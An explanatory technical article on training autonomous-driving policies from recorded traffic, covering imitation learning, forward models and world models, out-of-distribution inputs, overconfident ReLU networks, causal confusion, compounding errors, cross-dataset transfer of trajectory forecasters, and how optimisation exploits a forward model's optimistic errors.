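# Uncertainty penalties in learned driving policies, and why driving forecasts fail on unfamiliar inputs

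## How a car can learn to drive from recorded traffic

A driving policy is a function that maps what a car observes to an action, which specifies how much to accelerate or brake and how much to steer. In a learned policy, the function is a neural network whose behaviour comes from training instead of rules written by engineers. Recorded traffic is a cheaper and safer source of training data than trial and error on public roads, where some errors would cause crashes. Cameras above a road or sensors on ordinary cars can record millions of examples of how people drive and how the traffic around them moves.

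One family of methods uses these recordings to build a model that forecasts traffic, then trains the policy in the forecast traffic. The forecasts become arbitrary for situations and actions that the recordings hardly contain, and the policy can end up relying on the errors. A common countermeasure is an uncertainty penalty, a term in the training loss that grows with the model's epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to lack of data.

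### The parts, in one traffic situation

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) in dense motorway traffic, 30 m behind its leader, the car directly in front, which is moving at the same speed. The leader starts to brake at 3 m/s². If the car behind does nothing, the gap closes in about four and a half seconds. If it brakes just as hard but starts one second later than the leader, both cars stop with 5 m between them. How good an action is now depends on where all the cars will be several seconds later, which is why forecasts matter.

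The state, written $s_t$, is the information about the scene at time $t$. *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic* (Henaff, Canziani and LeCun, 2019) uses recordings from cameras above Interstate 80 in the United States. The state in that paper is the car's position and velocity, plus a small top-down picture showing lane markings in one colour and neighbouring cars as rectangles in another. Many newer systems take camera images directly as input.

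The action $a_t$ is a pair of numbers, one for acceleration or braking and one for the change in steering angle. A camera above the road cannot record these numbers directly, but Canziani explains in *Prediction and Policy learning Under Uncertainty (PPUU)* that they can be calculated from the car's path by inverting the equations of motion. For a car moving straight at constant speed, both numbers are zero.

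A cost $C(s_t)$ is a number that is high when the state is bad. On the motorway, it can combine closeness to other cars with overlap with the lane markings. In Canziani's version, the safety distance grows with speed, so a gap that adds nothing to the cost at a crawl can add a lot at 25 m/s.

The forward model $f$ takes past states and an action and predicts the next state. Training compares the prediction with the state that actually followed in the recording and reduces the squared difference. To look further ahead, the model runs on its own output:

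$$\hat s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t),\qquad \hat s_{t+2}=f(\hat s_{t+1},a_{t+1}),\qquad \dots$$

The hat marks a prediction, and the resulting sequence is called a rollout. If the leader brakes and the car behind holds its speed, the first one-second step should shrink the gap by 1.5 m. The second step starts from that predicted gap rather than a new measurement, so any error in the first step carries over. Large forward models that predict camera or lidar data are usually called world models.

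The car ahead may brake gently or hard, and the state often doesn't contain enough information to predict which. Henaff and colleagues therefore gave their forward model an additional random input, so that different draws produce different futures. Without this input, the model averages over the possible futures and predicts blurry images.

### Copying, searching and practising

Imitation learning needs no forward model. For each recorded moment the policy $\pi_\psi$ (with network weights $\psi$) proposes an action, and training shrinks the difference from what the human did:

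$$\min_\psi \sum_t \lVert \pi_\psi(s_t)-a_t\rVert^2$$

If drivers in the recordings eased off when a car 30 m ahead slowed down, the policy will too. Imitation is simple and improves with more data. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) still count it as the dominant source of supervision.

Once the policy is driving, its own actions determine what it sees next, so its errors can compound. If it brakes slightly late, the car ends up closer to the one ahead than the human drivers usually were. The policy has fewer examples from that position, so its next action is likely to be worse. Another weakness is that little changes in a typical recorded second, so a network can get a low training error by extrapolating its current speed. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which documents an openly released policy, reports that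 the car brakes too late as a result when the one ahead slows down. To address this, the developers withheld the speed reading until the network had learned to interpret the camera images.

In early tests on the I-80 recordings, a policy that had learned to copy single actions reached the end of the road section safely in only 7.3% of runs, compared with 16.2% for a policy that never touched the controls. Henaff and colleagues had only 45 minutes of traffic to learn from, however. KE:SAI trained on about 1,800 hours and got competitive results on six benchmarks from imitation alone, so the early results are more useful for illustrating the pitfall than for judging imitation today.

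Model-predictive control (MPC) goes about it differently and can do without a policy network. At every step the car's computer searches for the sequence of $T$ actions whose rollout has the lowest total cost:

$$\min_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+T-1}} \ \sum_{i=1}^{T} C(\hat s_{t+i})$$

The car carries out the first action of the chosen sequence, discards the rest, and searches again from the next observation. If the car ahead is slowing, the candidates might include holding speed, braking gently, braking hard and changing lane. It rejects holding speed because that rollout ends in a collision with the car ahead.

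Model-predictive control (MPC) has to do its computation while the car is moving, and this can be slow. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Choromanska, 2026), which uses a related method, reports a hundredfold speed-up from compressing the world model's internal representation. Even with that speed-up, rolling 256 candidate trajectories forward by eight frames takes 0.8 seconds, in which a car at 25 m/s travels 20 m. The experiment also takes its goals from the recorded future, so it measures the quality of the world model and is not yet a way to drive.

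It is also possible to do the searching beforehand, by training a policy through the forward model's rollouts. Training picks a starting state from the recordings. The policy chooses an action, the forward model predicts the next state, the policy acts on that prediction, and the loop runs for $T$ steps:

$$\min_\psi \ \sum_{i=1}^{T} C(\hat s_{t+i}),\qquad \hat s_{t+i}=f\big(\hat s_{t+i-1},\,\pi_\psi(\hat s_{t+i-1})\big)$$

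Each operation in this chain is differentiable, so training can compute how a small change in the policy's weights would change the total cost. It then adjusts those weights to reduce the cost, while the forward model stays fixed. If the car is too close to the car ahead in the fourth second of the rollout, training can correct the action taken in the first second. Henaff and colleagues trained their policy this way, with an added uncertainty penalty, and named the method MPUR. On the road, such a policy needs only one pass through a network per decision, but by then any errors in the forward model have been built into the policy.

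For an imitator, the recordings define good driving, bad habits included. A forward model needs them only to learn how traffic moves, since the cost function specifies what is desirable. A policy trained with a forward model can therefore do things no recorded driver did, but the recordings contain no data on what would happen next.

### Unfamiliar scenes and unfamiliar actions

The training distribution is the probability distribution that the training examples come from. For a forward model it covers pairs of a state and an action, and it splits into two factors:

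$$p(s,a)=p(s)\,p(a\mid s)$$

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one with very low probability under this distribution, where the cutoff for "very low" is a matter of choice. Since the probability is a product of two factors, a low value of either one can make an input OOD.

When $p(s)$ is tiny, the scene is unfamiliar. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, gives examples from its simulator: a flooded cul-de-sac, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, an elephant. When $p(a\mid s)$ is tiny, the scene may be ordinary and only the action strange. For example, motorway recordings contain many leaders slowing down 30 m ahead, but almost no drivers who respond by braking with full force or swerving onto the hard shoulder. The forward model therefore has almost no data on the outcomes of those actions. A monitor that checks only the camera images would raise no alarm, because every image looks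 routine.

Unfamiliar inputs are a bigger problem for forward models than for imitation policies. An imitation policy takes only the state as input, so only the scene can be unfamiliar. A forward model also takes an action, which is supplied by the search or the training, and these try out action sequences whether or not anyone has ever driven them.

A scene can be unfamiliar to a driving model even if it looks ordinary to a person. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) took simulated turns that a driving model normally completes and rotated the car on the spot by 4° at the entry to the junction. Across three models, between a fifth and a third of the turns then failed, but only when the car was rotated towards one particular side, which differed by model. Shifting the car sideways by 5 cm made a turn fail in only 1 of 176 runs. Human drivers rarely enter a junction 4° off, so a gap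 in the training data is a plausible explanation, though it may not be the whole one. When the team trained its own policy on recoveries from such deviations, the policy handled injected deviations better but did not improve on the turns it drove by itself.

### Comparing with a recording, or letting the car act

An open-loop test compares a model's output with a recording. The output doesn't affect what comes next, so the test needs only recorded data. Three public datasets are often used. nuScenes contains camera, lidar and radar recordings of city driving in Boston and Singapore. Argoverse 2 covers six US cities, and a large part of it is for forecasting the motion of other road users. Waymo's vehicles recorded the Waymo Open Dataset, which now includes rare situations for testing end-to-end driving. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists displacement error among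 the typical measures on nuScenes and the Waymo dataset.

Displacement error is the distance between predicted and actual positions. Suppose a forecast has the leader continuing at 25 m/s when in fact it brakes at 3 m/s²:

| Time | Forecast position | Actual position | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 25 m | 23.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 2 s | 50 m | 44 m | 6 m |
| 3 s | 75 m | 61.5 m | 13.5 m |

The average displacement error (ADE) is (1.5 + 6 + 13.5) / 3 = 7 m. The final displacement error (FDE) is the last entry, 13.5 m. A forecast with the same size errors in the opposite direction, predicting that the leader would brake much harder than it did, would get the same scores. That forecast would make the car behind brake too early, whereas the forecast in the table could make it hit the leader.

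The same measure can also score a policy's own planned path. NVIDIA reports an error of 0.911 m over 6.4 seconds for its driving model Alpamayo 2 Super on 1,434 difficult samples. This figure is a minADE₆, which counts only the best of six proposed trajectories, chosen by comparing them with the recorded path. A car on the road can't choose this way because it has no recording of what happens next.

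In a closed-loop test, the car carries out the model's action, the simulator computes the new situation, and the model must respond to it. Low displacement error is a poor guide to success in these tests. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared seven methods and found a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and closed-loop driving score. The method with the smallest error came second to last in driving. The negative correlation is in the expected direction, with less error going with better driving, but seven methods are too few to distinguish a weak relation from none.

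Newer open-loop benchmarks do better. NAVSIM checks whether a four-second plan causes a collision, leaves the road or makes too little progress, and its score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving across eight methods. But a benchmark can rank models well and still miss a weakness they all share. Gao and colleagues found that four models planned turns successfully in 86–95% of NAVSIM cases but completed only 9–68% of turns in closed loop, depending on the model and the simulator. In most of the failures, the car left the road or hit something beside it; only about a tenth were collisions with other vehicles. Every NAVSIM case starts at or near a position that a human driver had reached, so the model doesn't have to deal with the consequences of its own earlier errors.

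The replay test falls between these two kinds of test. The tested car acts freely while all other cars repeat their recorded trajectories. *DriveE2E* (2025) uses this method, as did Henaff and colleagues, who had no realistic model of drivers that react. If the tested car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind stays on its recorded trajectory and may hit it, so the test can penalize cautious driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) instead classifies replay as "open-loop simulation" because the surrounding traffic doesn't react to the car.

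### What current systems use

Current designs combine these methods. End-to-end policies, which are trained as a whole from sensor input to driving output, dominate research, and Guan and colleagues note that the usual output is now a planned trajectory for a controller to follow. Raquel Urtasun, who runs Waabi, a self-driving company selling an alternative, said in Observer's *How Waabi’s Raquel Urtasun Is Building One A.I. Brain to Drive Trucks* (2026) that networks going straight from sensors to actions have become mainstream in driver-assistance systems, where a human is still on board. Waymo's driverless cars run a few large models plus a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory, and the company uses its world model as a simulator. NVIDIA refined Alpamayo 2 Super with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. The product closest to the idea of practising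 inside a forecast is openpilot, a driver-assistance system from the company comma. Its 2025 version 0.10 replaced hand-coded MPC with a world model for planning, and according to the release notes, *openpilot 0.11*, the next policy was trained entirely on video and plans generated by a world model. That policy still learns partly by imitation, because it drives through the world model's rollouts but learns to copy the actions the world model proposes.

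## Why forecasts become unreliable away from the training data

A driving policy trained inside a world model, as openpilot's now is, learns about traffic from the model's forecasts. These forecasts can be very good near the training data, but they become unreliable away from it for several reasons. Training does not determine the model's output on unfamiliar inputs, and its confidence need not fall there. The model may also depend on cues that work only in the recordings, and small errors grow once a model or a policy runs on its own output. More data helps with some of these problems much more than with others.

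### Extrapolation

Suppose a forward model has to learn how strongly a car slows down for a given position of the brake pedal. The recordings contain only ordinary driving, with the pedal never more than 30% down:

| Pedal position | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceleration (m/s²) | 0 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.0 |

Let $x$ be the pedal position in tenths. The straight line that fits best is $0.03+0.98x$. The cubic polynomial $0.1x^3-0.45x^2+1.45x$ passes through all four points exactly, and so does a small neural network made of ReLU units. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. One such network is

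$$g(x)=1.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-0.3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)+0.3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)+c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-3)$$

The last unit outputs zero at every recorded point, so the value of $c$ has no effect on the training error. Training therefore has no reason to change $c$, which keeps whatever value it had at random initialisation. The models give these decelerations for pedal positions that are not in the recordings:

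| Model | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2.48 | 4.93 | 9.83 |
| Cubic | 2.38 | 8.50 | 69.50 |
| Network, $c=0$ | 2.45 | 5.20 | 10.70 |
| Network, $c=-2$ | 2.45 | 1.20 | −3.30 |

At 25% braking, between two recorded points, the models agree to within about 0.1 m/s². At full braking, the cubic predicts that the car slows at seven times the acceleration of gravity, and the last network predicts that it speeds up. The line is more plausible but still overestimates the braking. With a friction coefficient of 0.7, tyres on a level road can't slow a car by more than about 6.9 m/s². From 25 m/s, the line predicts a stop within 32 m, but the car needs about 46 m.

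Testing on held-out recordings would not reveal this, because their pedal positions also lie between 0% and 30%. Weight decay, a common training term that favours small weights, would pull $c$ towards zero and make the network continue its last slope. The answer would be more predictable, but it would come from the training procedure rather than from data about hard braking.

Real recordings usually contain only a few examples of hard braking. Training minimises the average error, so if one example in 10,000 has a squared error of 25, it adds only 0.0025 to the average. A slight improvement on the other 9,999 can therefore lower the average more than correcting that one example would.

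### Confidence far from the data

A bad forecast would do less harm if it came with low confidence. But in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that classifiers built from ReLU units almost always give high confidence to inputs far from the training data.

A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat boundaries. Within each region, every output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the scaled input eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From then on the score for class $k$ is

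$$f_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x)+b_k$$

where $v_k$ and $b_k$ are fixed. The network turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_r e^{f_r}}$$

The gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the probability of the highest-scoring class tends to 1. The exception is a region where two classes have exactly the same slope, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

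Suppose the two classes are "the leader brakes" and "the leader holds its speed", and one score exceeds the other by $0.5\alpha$. The network's confidence is then 73% at $\alpha=2$, 99.3% at $\alpha=10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha=20$, without any additional evidence about the leader. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only increases how far away the input must be for the network to reach the same confidence.

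In a radial basis function network, each unit responds only near a stored training point. Far from the data, all scores therefore fade to zero and every class becomes about equally probable. Hein and colleagues also reduced the overconfidence of ordinary networks by training them to give low confidence on noise images. A later method, from *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), adds an extra class whose probability provably comes to dominate far from the data.

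The theorem only partly applies to driving. Many forecasters output several candidate trajectories and use softmax to assign them probabilities, so the same algebra applies. But the theorem describes inputs that grow without limit, while pixel values lie between 0 and 1. A car standing 4° off at a junction isn't far from the training data in this sense either. The theorem removes a reason to expect low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but whether forecasters are overconfident in traffic has to be measured.

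Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, describe many failures as silent, meaning that the forecast trajectories still look plausible and the reported uncertainty doesn't rise. They therefore propose an alarm based on the forecast errors. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, compared scores for recognising unfamiliar scenes on the Shifts dataset, whose test scenes include cities and kinds of weather absent from training. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar scene, the existing scores picked out the unfamiliar one in only 51–57% of cases, where guessing gives 50%. The scores from robust imitative planning, a cautious planning method, were no better with five models than with one. A new score computed from the network's gradients reached 71%, so the network contained usable information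 that the older scores missed.

### Cues that work only in the recordings

A model can also fail because it has learned the wrong thing from good data. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a policy that learns to drive from images showing both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy can get a low training error by braking when the light is on, even though the light is an effect of braking. When the policy drives by itself, the light comes on only after it brakes, so a policy that waits for the light won't brake.

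The same failure can happen without a dashboard light if the policy receives its previous action as an input. Suppose a driver brakes for two seconds in every forty, and a camera records ten frames per second, so 20 of every 400 frames show braking. A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong only twice, when braking starts and when it ends. It is therefore 99.5% accurate on the recording, but if it starts out not braking when it drives, it will never brake.

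Driving experiments have produced the same pattern. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a realistic driving simulation in which two policies had identical architectures, but only one of them received the car's recent path:

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
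| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with more information predicted the recorded actions better but drove worse. The collision counts alone are weak evidence because they vary so much, but the other driving measures also show that it drove worse. The late braking of KE:SAI's policy looks like a recent example of the same fault.

De Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can work with any subset of the inputs, then finding out which subset to rely on by letting the network drive or by asking an expert what to do in selected states. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on the previous action, and its method needs no driving during training. *GABRIL* (2025) still describes causal confusion as common, and uses recordings of where people look to guide the policy towards relevant parts of the image.

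These experiments concern policies, but a forward model could make a similar mistake. In the recordings, drivers often brake because the car ahead is slowing down. A forward model might therefore learn to use a driver's braking to predict that the car ahead will slow down. That works as long as human drivers choose the actions. When a policy in training tries braking for no reason, the model could wrongly forecast that the car ahead will slow down.

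### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a bound on how much an imitator's compounding errors can cost. Let $\pi^*$ be the expert's policy and $\pi$ the imitator's, and let $\epsilon$ be the average probability that the imitator chooses a different action in the states the expert visits. A drive has $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1. The expected total cost $J$ then satisfies

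$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

To see why, start the expert and the imitator in the same state and give them the same chance events. They remain in identical states until they first choose different actions. If $\epsilon_t$ is the probability of a disagreement at step $t$ in the expert's states, the probability that they have parted by step $t$ is at most

$$\epsilon_1+\dots+\epsilon_t\ \le\ \epsilon_1+\dots+\epsilon_T\ =\ T\epsilon$$

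Once the imitator and the expert diverge, the error measured in the expert's states no longer describes the imitator's behavior, so the imitator's cost at each step can exceed the expert's by up to 1. The expected extra cost is therefore at most $T\epsilon$ per step and at most $T^2\epsilon$ over $T$ steps.

With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $T=100$ (ten seconds at ten decisions per second), the bound is 100. Each step's cost is at most 1, so the total over 100 steps can't exceed 100 anyway, and the bound adds no information. If the error rate is the same at every step, and a single mistake adds 1 to the cost of that step and every later one, the expected extra cost is the sum of $1-0.99^t$ over the 100 steps, which is about 37.

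Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the condition for linear growth. If one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the imitator itself reaches. For $u=1$ the growth compares as follows:

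| | $T=100$, $\epsilon=0.01$ | $T=100$, $\epsilon=0.0001$ | $T=200$, $\epsilon=0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic bound | 100 | 1 | 4 |
| Every mistake permanent | 37 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Linear bound | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A drift of a few centimetres, which a good driver corrects within a second, has a small $u$. If a mistake makes a crash unavoidable, $u$ can be as large as the number of steps left, and the linear bound becomes quadratic again.

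Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to get a low error rate in the states the imitator itself reaches. The current policy drives, an expert supplies the correct action for each state the policy reaches, and training continues on all the data collected so far. They tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. On a public road, the same procedure could mean letting a poor policy drive to find out where it goes wrong.

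The quadratic bound depends only on whether two actions are the same, which suits a choice between a few discrete actions. Steering is continuous, and an imitator will almost never match the expert's angle exactly, so $\epsilon$ would be close to 1. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct problems with continuous actions in which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though disturbances die out by themselves and the expert's policy is simple. In their examples, policies can avoid this by committing to several actions at a time or drawing actions from a more complicated distribution. Ordinary imitation also works if the expert's data are sufficiently spread out. The result describes the worst case and doesn't imply that every imitator will fail this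 way.

Forward models have a related problem when they run on their own predictions. Let $\delta$ be the new error that each step adds, and let $L$ be the factor by which a step magnifies the error already present:

$$e_{t+1}\le L\,e_t+\delta$$

With $\delta=0.1$ m and 50 steps, this bound on the position error is 1 m for $L=0.9$, 5 m for $L=1$ and about 21 m for $L=1.05$. These figures assume that $\delta$ stays constant, but once the predicted states leave the training distribution, the error added at each step can be arbitrarily large.

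### Forecasters on other datasets and other roads

Public datasets make it possible to measure what happens when a forecaster leaves home. Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024), in *UniTraj*, converted nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset to a common format. They trained three forecasters on each and tested every resulting model on all three. The models saw two seconds of traffic and predicted the next six. The error measure takes the final displacement error of the best of six forecasts and adds up to 1 if the model gave that forecast a low probability. For MTR, a forecaster with 60 million parameters, the results were:

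| Training data | Trajectories | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

The numbers can be compared only within a column, because some datasets are harder than others. On the Waymo data, the model trained on nuScenes has about three and a half times the error of the model trained on Waymo. On the nuScenes data, the model trained on Waymo has only 8% more error than the model trained on nuScenes. Dataset size does not fully explain this difference. When Feng and colleagues cut every training set to 30,000 examples and used a smaller forecaster, Waymo still transferred best and nuScenes worst. The Waymo data contain about twice the share of left and right turns and fewer easy cases.

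Datasets also differ in their sensors and labels, so some of the loss in accuracy may have little to do with traffic. To reduce that influence, Feng and colleagues used a single dataset, nuPlan, and trained each model on 10,000 examples from one city. On Pittsburgh data, the model trained in Pittsburgh had an error of 2.4, compared with 4.1 for the Boston model and 4.9 for the model from Singapore, where people drive on the left.

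Newer papers find the same kind of loss, though its size depends heavily on which datasets are used for training and testing. *MAVEN-T* (2026) trained a forecaster on highD, recordings of German motorways, and tested it on NGSIM, the American collection that includes the I-80 recordings. The average error rose by 21.9%, compared with 27.4% for an earlier method. *COTTA* (2026), which adapts an American-trained forecaster to Korean roads, cites a loss of 20–30% when forecasters trained on Argoverse 2 are tested on nuScenes, close to MTR's loss in the table. *HetroD* (2026) applied the UniTraj procedure to dense mixed traffic filmed by drones and again found large gaps between datasets. Models trained on drone recordings did better on other drone recordings than models trained on data from cars, which the paper attributes partly to the drones' unobstructed view.

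In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) trained a network to represent the scenes in 24 datasets, then measured how similar the datasets were. The similarity scores correlated strongly with how well forecasters transferred between datasets. If this correlation holds up, a developer could estimate part of the performance loss on a new dataset before training a forecaster.

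A forecaster can fail in its home city too if the road has an unusual shape. In an older experiment, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, took scenes from the first Argoverse dataset, recorded in Pittsburgh and Miami, and bent the road ahead into a single curve, a double curve or a series of ripples. They slowed the car's recorded approach wherever it was too fast for the new curve, using the limit

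$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{\mu g R}$$

with friction coefficient $\mu=0.7$, gravity $g$ and curve radius $R$. For a radius of 50 m that is about 18.5 m/s. For each scene they then searched for the alteration that pushed the most forecast points off the road. The share of scenes with at least one such point changed as follows:

| Forecaster | Original roads | Altered roads |
|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2% | 82% |
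| WIMP | 1% | 63% |
| LaneGCN | 1% | 66% |
| Rule-based lane following | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows that the altered roads were drivable. The learned forecasters received the new road layout as input but still predicted that cars would leave the road. One plausible reason is that most recorded cars go roughly straight, so a forecaster can do well in training by continuing the car's past motion and making little use of the map.

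These percentages come from a search for the worst alteration, so they don't estimate how often the forecasters would fail on ordinary trips. But Bahari and colleagues also searched maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for roads like the altered ones, and found real places where the forecasts left the road. Additional training on altered scenes cut the share of failing scenes by 30% without making the forecasts less accurate on the original data, though more than half of the failures remained.

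### Whether more data removes the problem

Another possible explanation is that these models had too little data, or data from too few places, and there is good evidence for it. In the UniTraj experiment, training MTR on all three datasets lowered its error on nuScenes from 2.86 to 2.27, enough for first place on the public nuScenes leaderboard at the time. The gains were largest for manoeuvres that are rare in nuScenes. The error fell from 8.13 to 2.98 for right U-turns and from 4.85 to 2.82 for left turns. The smaller forecaster's error was still falling when its training set reached the full two million trajectories. In 2026, *MAVEN-T* reported that joint training on three datasets reduced its worst loss to 12.3%.

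How well a forecaster works on unfamiliar data also depends on the model. *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested forecasters on datasets they weren't trained on and describes the results of MTR and Wayformer, another of the UniTraj forecasters, as promising. Methods that learn by filling in hidden parts of a single dataset did poorly. These results are consistent with the large losses that Feng and colleagues found with MTR and Wayformer, because a model can transfer better than its competitors and still do much worse than one trained on the target data.

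The pooled UniTraj model, however, was tested on datasets that had all contributed to its training. Its success shows that training on unfamiliar scenes helps, but not how the model would do on a fourth dataset. The gains were also uneven. Feng and colleagues sorted the nuScenes examples by how far a simple extrapolation of past motion missed the actual outcome. Pooling reduced the error from 2.73 to 2.23 on easy examples and from 4.52 to 2.97 on medium ones, but only from 4.25 to 4.20 on the hardest. In the hardest examples, a car does something that its past motion doesn't suggest, and the extra data contained relatively few such cases.

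Adding detail to each scene does not make up well for a lack of variety. *Beyond Features* (2025), which uses recordings from Germany and the United States, found no measurable improvement from map and vehicle information beyond what public datasets provide. Extra information can even cause failures through causal confusion. In the simple control tasks that de Haan and colleagues studied, policies given their previous action as an input sometimes matched policies without it only after many more demonstrations, and sometimes failed completely.

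A forward model must also predict the results of actions that drivers rarely take. Data from new cities adds new scenes but few of these actions, because drivers there still brake gently most of the time. The UniTraj collection, including nuPlan, contains 1,337 hours of driving, or about 48 million moments at ten per second. An action that people choose once in a million moments would appear about 48 times, spread across different roads and traffic conditions. A policy in training can try that action in every rollout, and it will do so more often if the forward model wrongly predicts a low cost.

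## How a policy exploits the errors of its forward model

Training a policy through a forward model means searching for actions with a low predicted cost. Because the search relies only on predictions, it can't distinguish a good action from one whose cost the model underestimates. The result is known as model exploitation. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) describes it as optimisation finding the places where the model is "erroneously optimistic".

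A forward model makes its largest errors on actions that were rare in its training data. Some of these errors make an action look better than it is. Optimisation picks the actions that look best, so it picks these overrated actions more often than random selection would.

The brake-pedal example shows how this can cause a crash. The straight line fitted to gentle braking predicted that a car at 25 m/s stops within 32 m, but the car actually needs about 46 m. Suppose a lorry is standing in the lane and the objective rewards progress as well as safety. Under this model, the best-scoring plan is to hold 25 m/s until 32 m before the lorry and then brake fully. On a real road, the car would hit the lorry at about 49 km/h. If the line had underestimated the brakes instead, the car would only have stopped too early.

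### One hundred unfamiliar actions

Suppose a policy can choose between one familiar action with a true cost of 0.8 and 100 unfamiliar actions, each with a true cost of 1.0. The model predicts the familiar action's cost correctly. Its errors on the unfamiliar actions are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, so on average it gets these right too. But the lowest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.51 standard deviations below the mean. The best predicted cost is therefore about

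$$1.0-2.51\times 0.3\approx 0.25$$

The policy passes over the familiar action and chooses one with a predicted cost of 0.25 and a true cost of 1.0. A wider search makes the prediction look better without improving the outcome:

| Unfamiliar actions | Average lowest predicted cost | Chance that one looks better than the familiar action | True cost if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 25% | 1.0 |
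| 10 | 0.54 | 95% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.25 | almost 100% | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | almost 100% | 1.0 |

A more accurate model helps only once its errors are small compared with the true difference of 0.2. With 100 unfamiliar actions and errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the policy still chooses wrongly 90% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.05, it chooses wrongly 0.3% of the time.

The errors of a real network are correlated. Pressing the brake pedal 90% or 95% of the way down will produce similar errors, so 100 similar actions are equivalent to fewer than 100 independent ones. If all 100 errors were identical, the chance of a wrong choice would drop back to 25%. But a policy has far more than 100 options. With ten possible actions per step, a rollout of 20 steps has $10^{20}$ possible action sequences. Errors can also be biased. If the model underestimates unfamiliar costs by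 0.2 on average, the lowest predicted cost in the example falls to 0.05.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect in reality, and $\hat J(\pi)$ the total that the model predicts. The model is exploitable if there are two policies with

$$J(\pi)>J(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi')>\hat J(\pi)$$

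The paper proves that if a policy may also change its behaviour over time, such a pair exists for every model that doesn't rank all policies in their true order, except in trivial cases where all policies get the same value. Restricting the choice to a small set of policies doesn't guarantee safety either. But the theorem shows only that a wrongly ranked pair exists. The difference between the two policies may be tiny, and training may never come near them.

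### Why trying an action corrects the error

In the example, about 25 of the 100 unfamiliar actions have a predicted cost below 0.8. If the car could try the one with the lowest prediction, it would measure a cost of 1.0, and retraining would raise the prediction accordingly. After about 25 such trials, the familiar action would have the lowest predicted cost. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* recommends this remedy, which applies the idea of DAgger to the forward model. A recent robotics method, World-VLA-Loop, also feeds the updated policy's behaviour back into its world model. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that a fixed simulator fails most often in states that only the changed policy visits.

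A fixed dataset never gains the outcome of the action that the model wrongly predicts will go well, so more training does not correct the prediction. On a public road, each of the 25 trials could end in a crash.

Trial and error can also leave overestimated costs uncorrected. If an unfamiliar action has a true cost of 0.5 but a predicted cost of 0.9, the policy has no reason to try it, so the error remains. As a result, the policy misses a better action but doesn't do anything dangerous.

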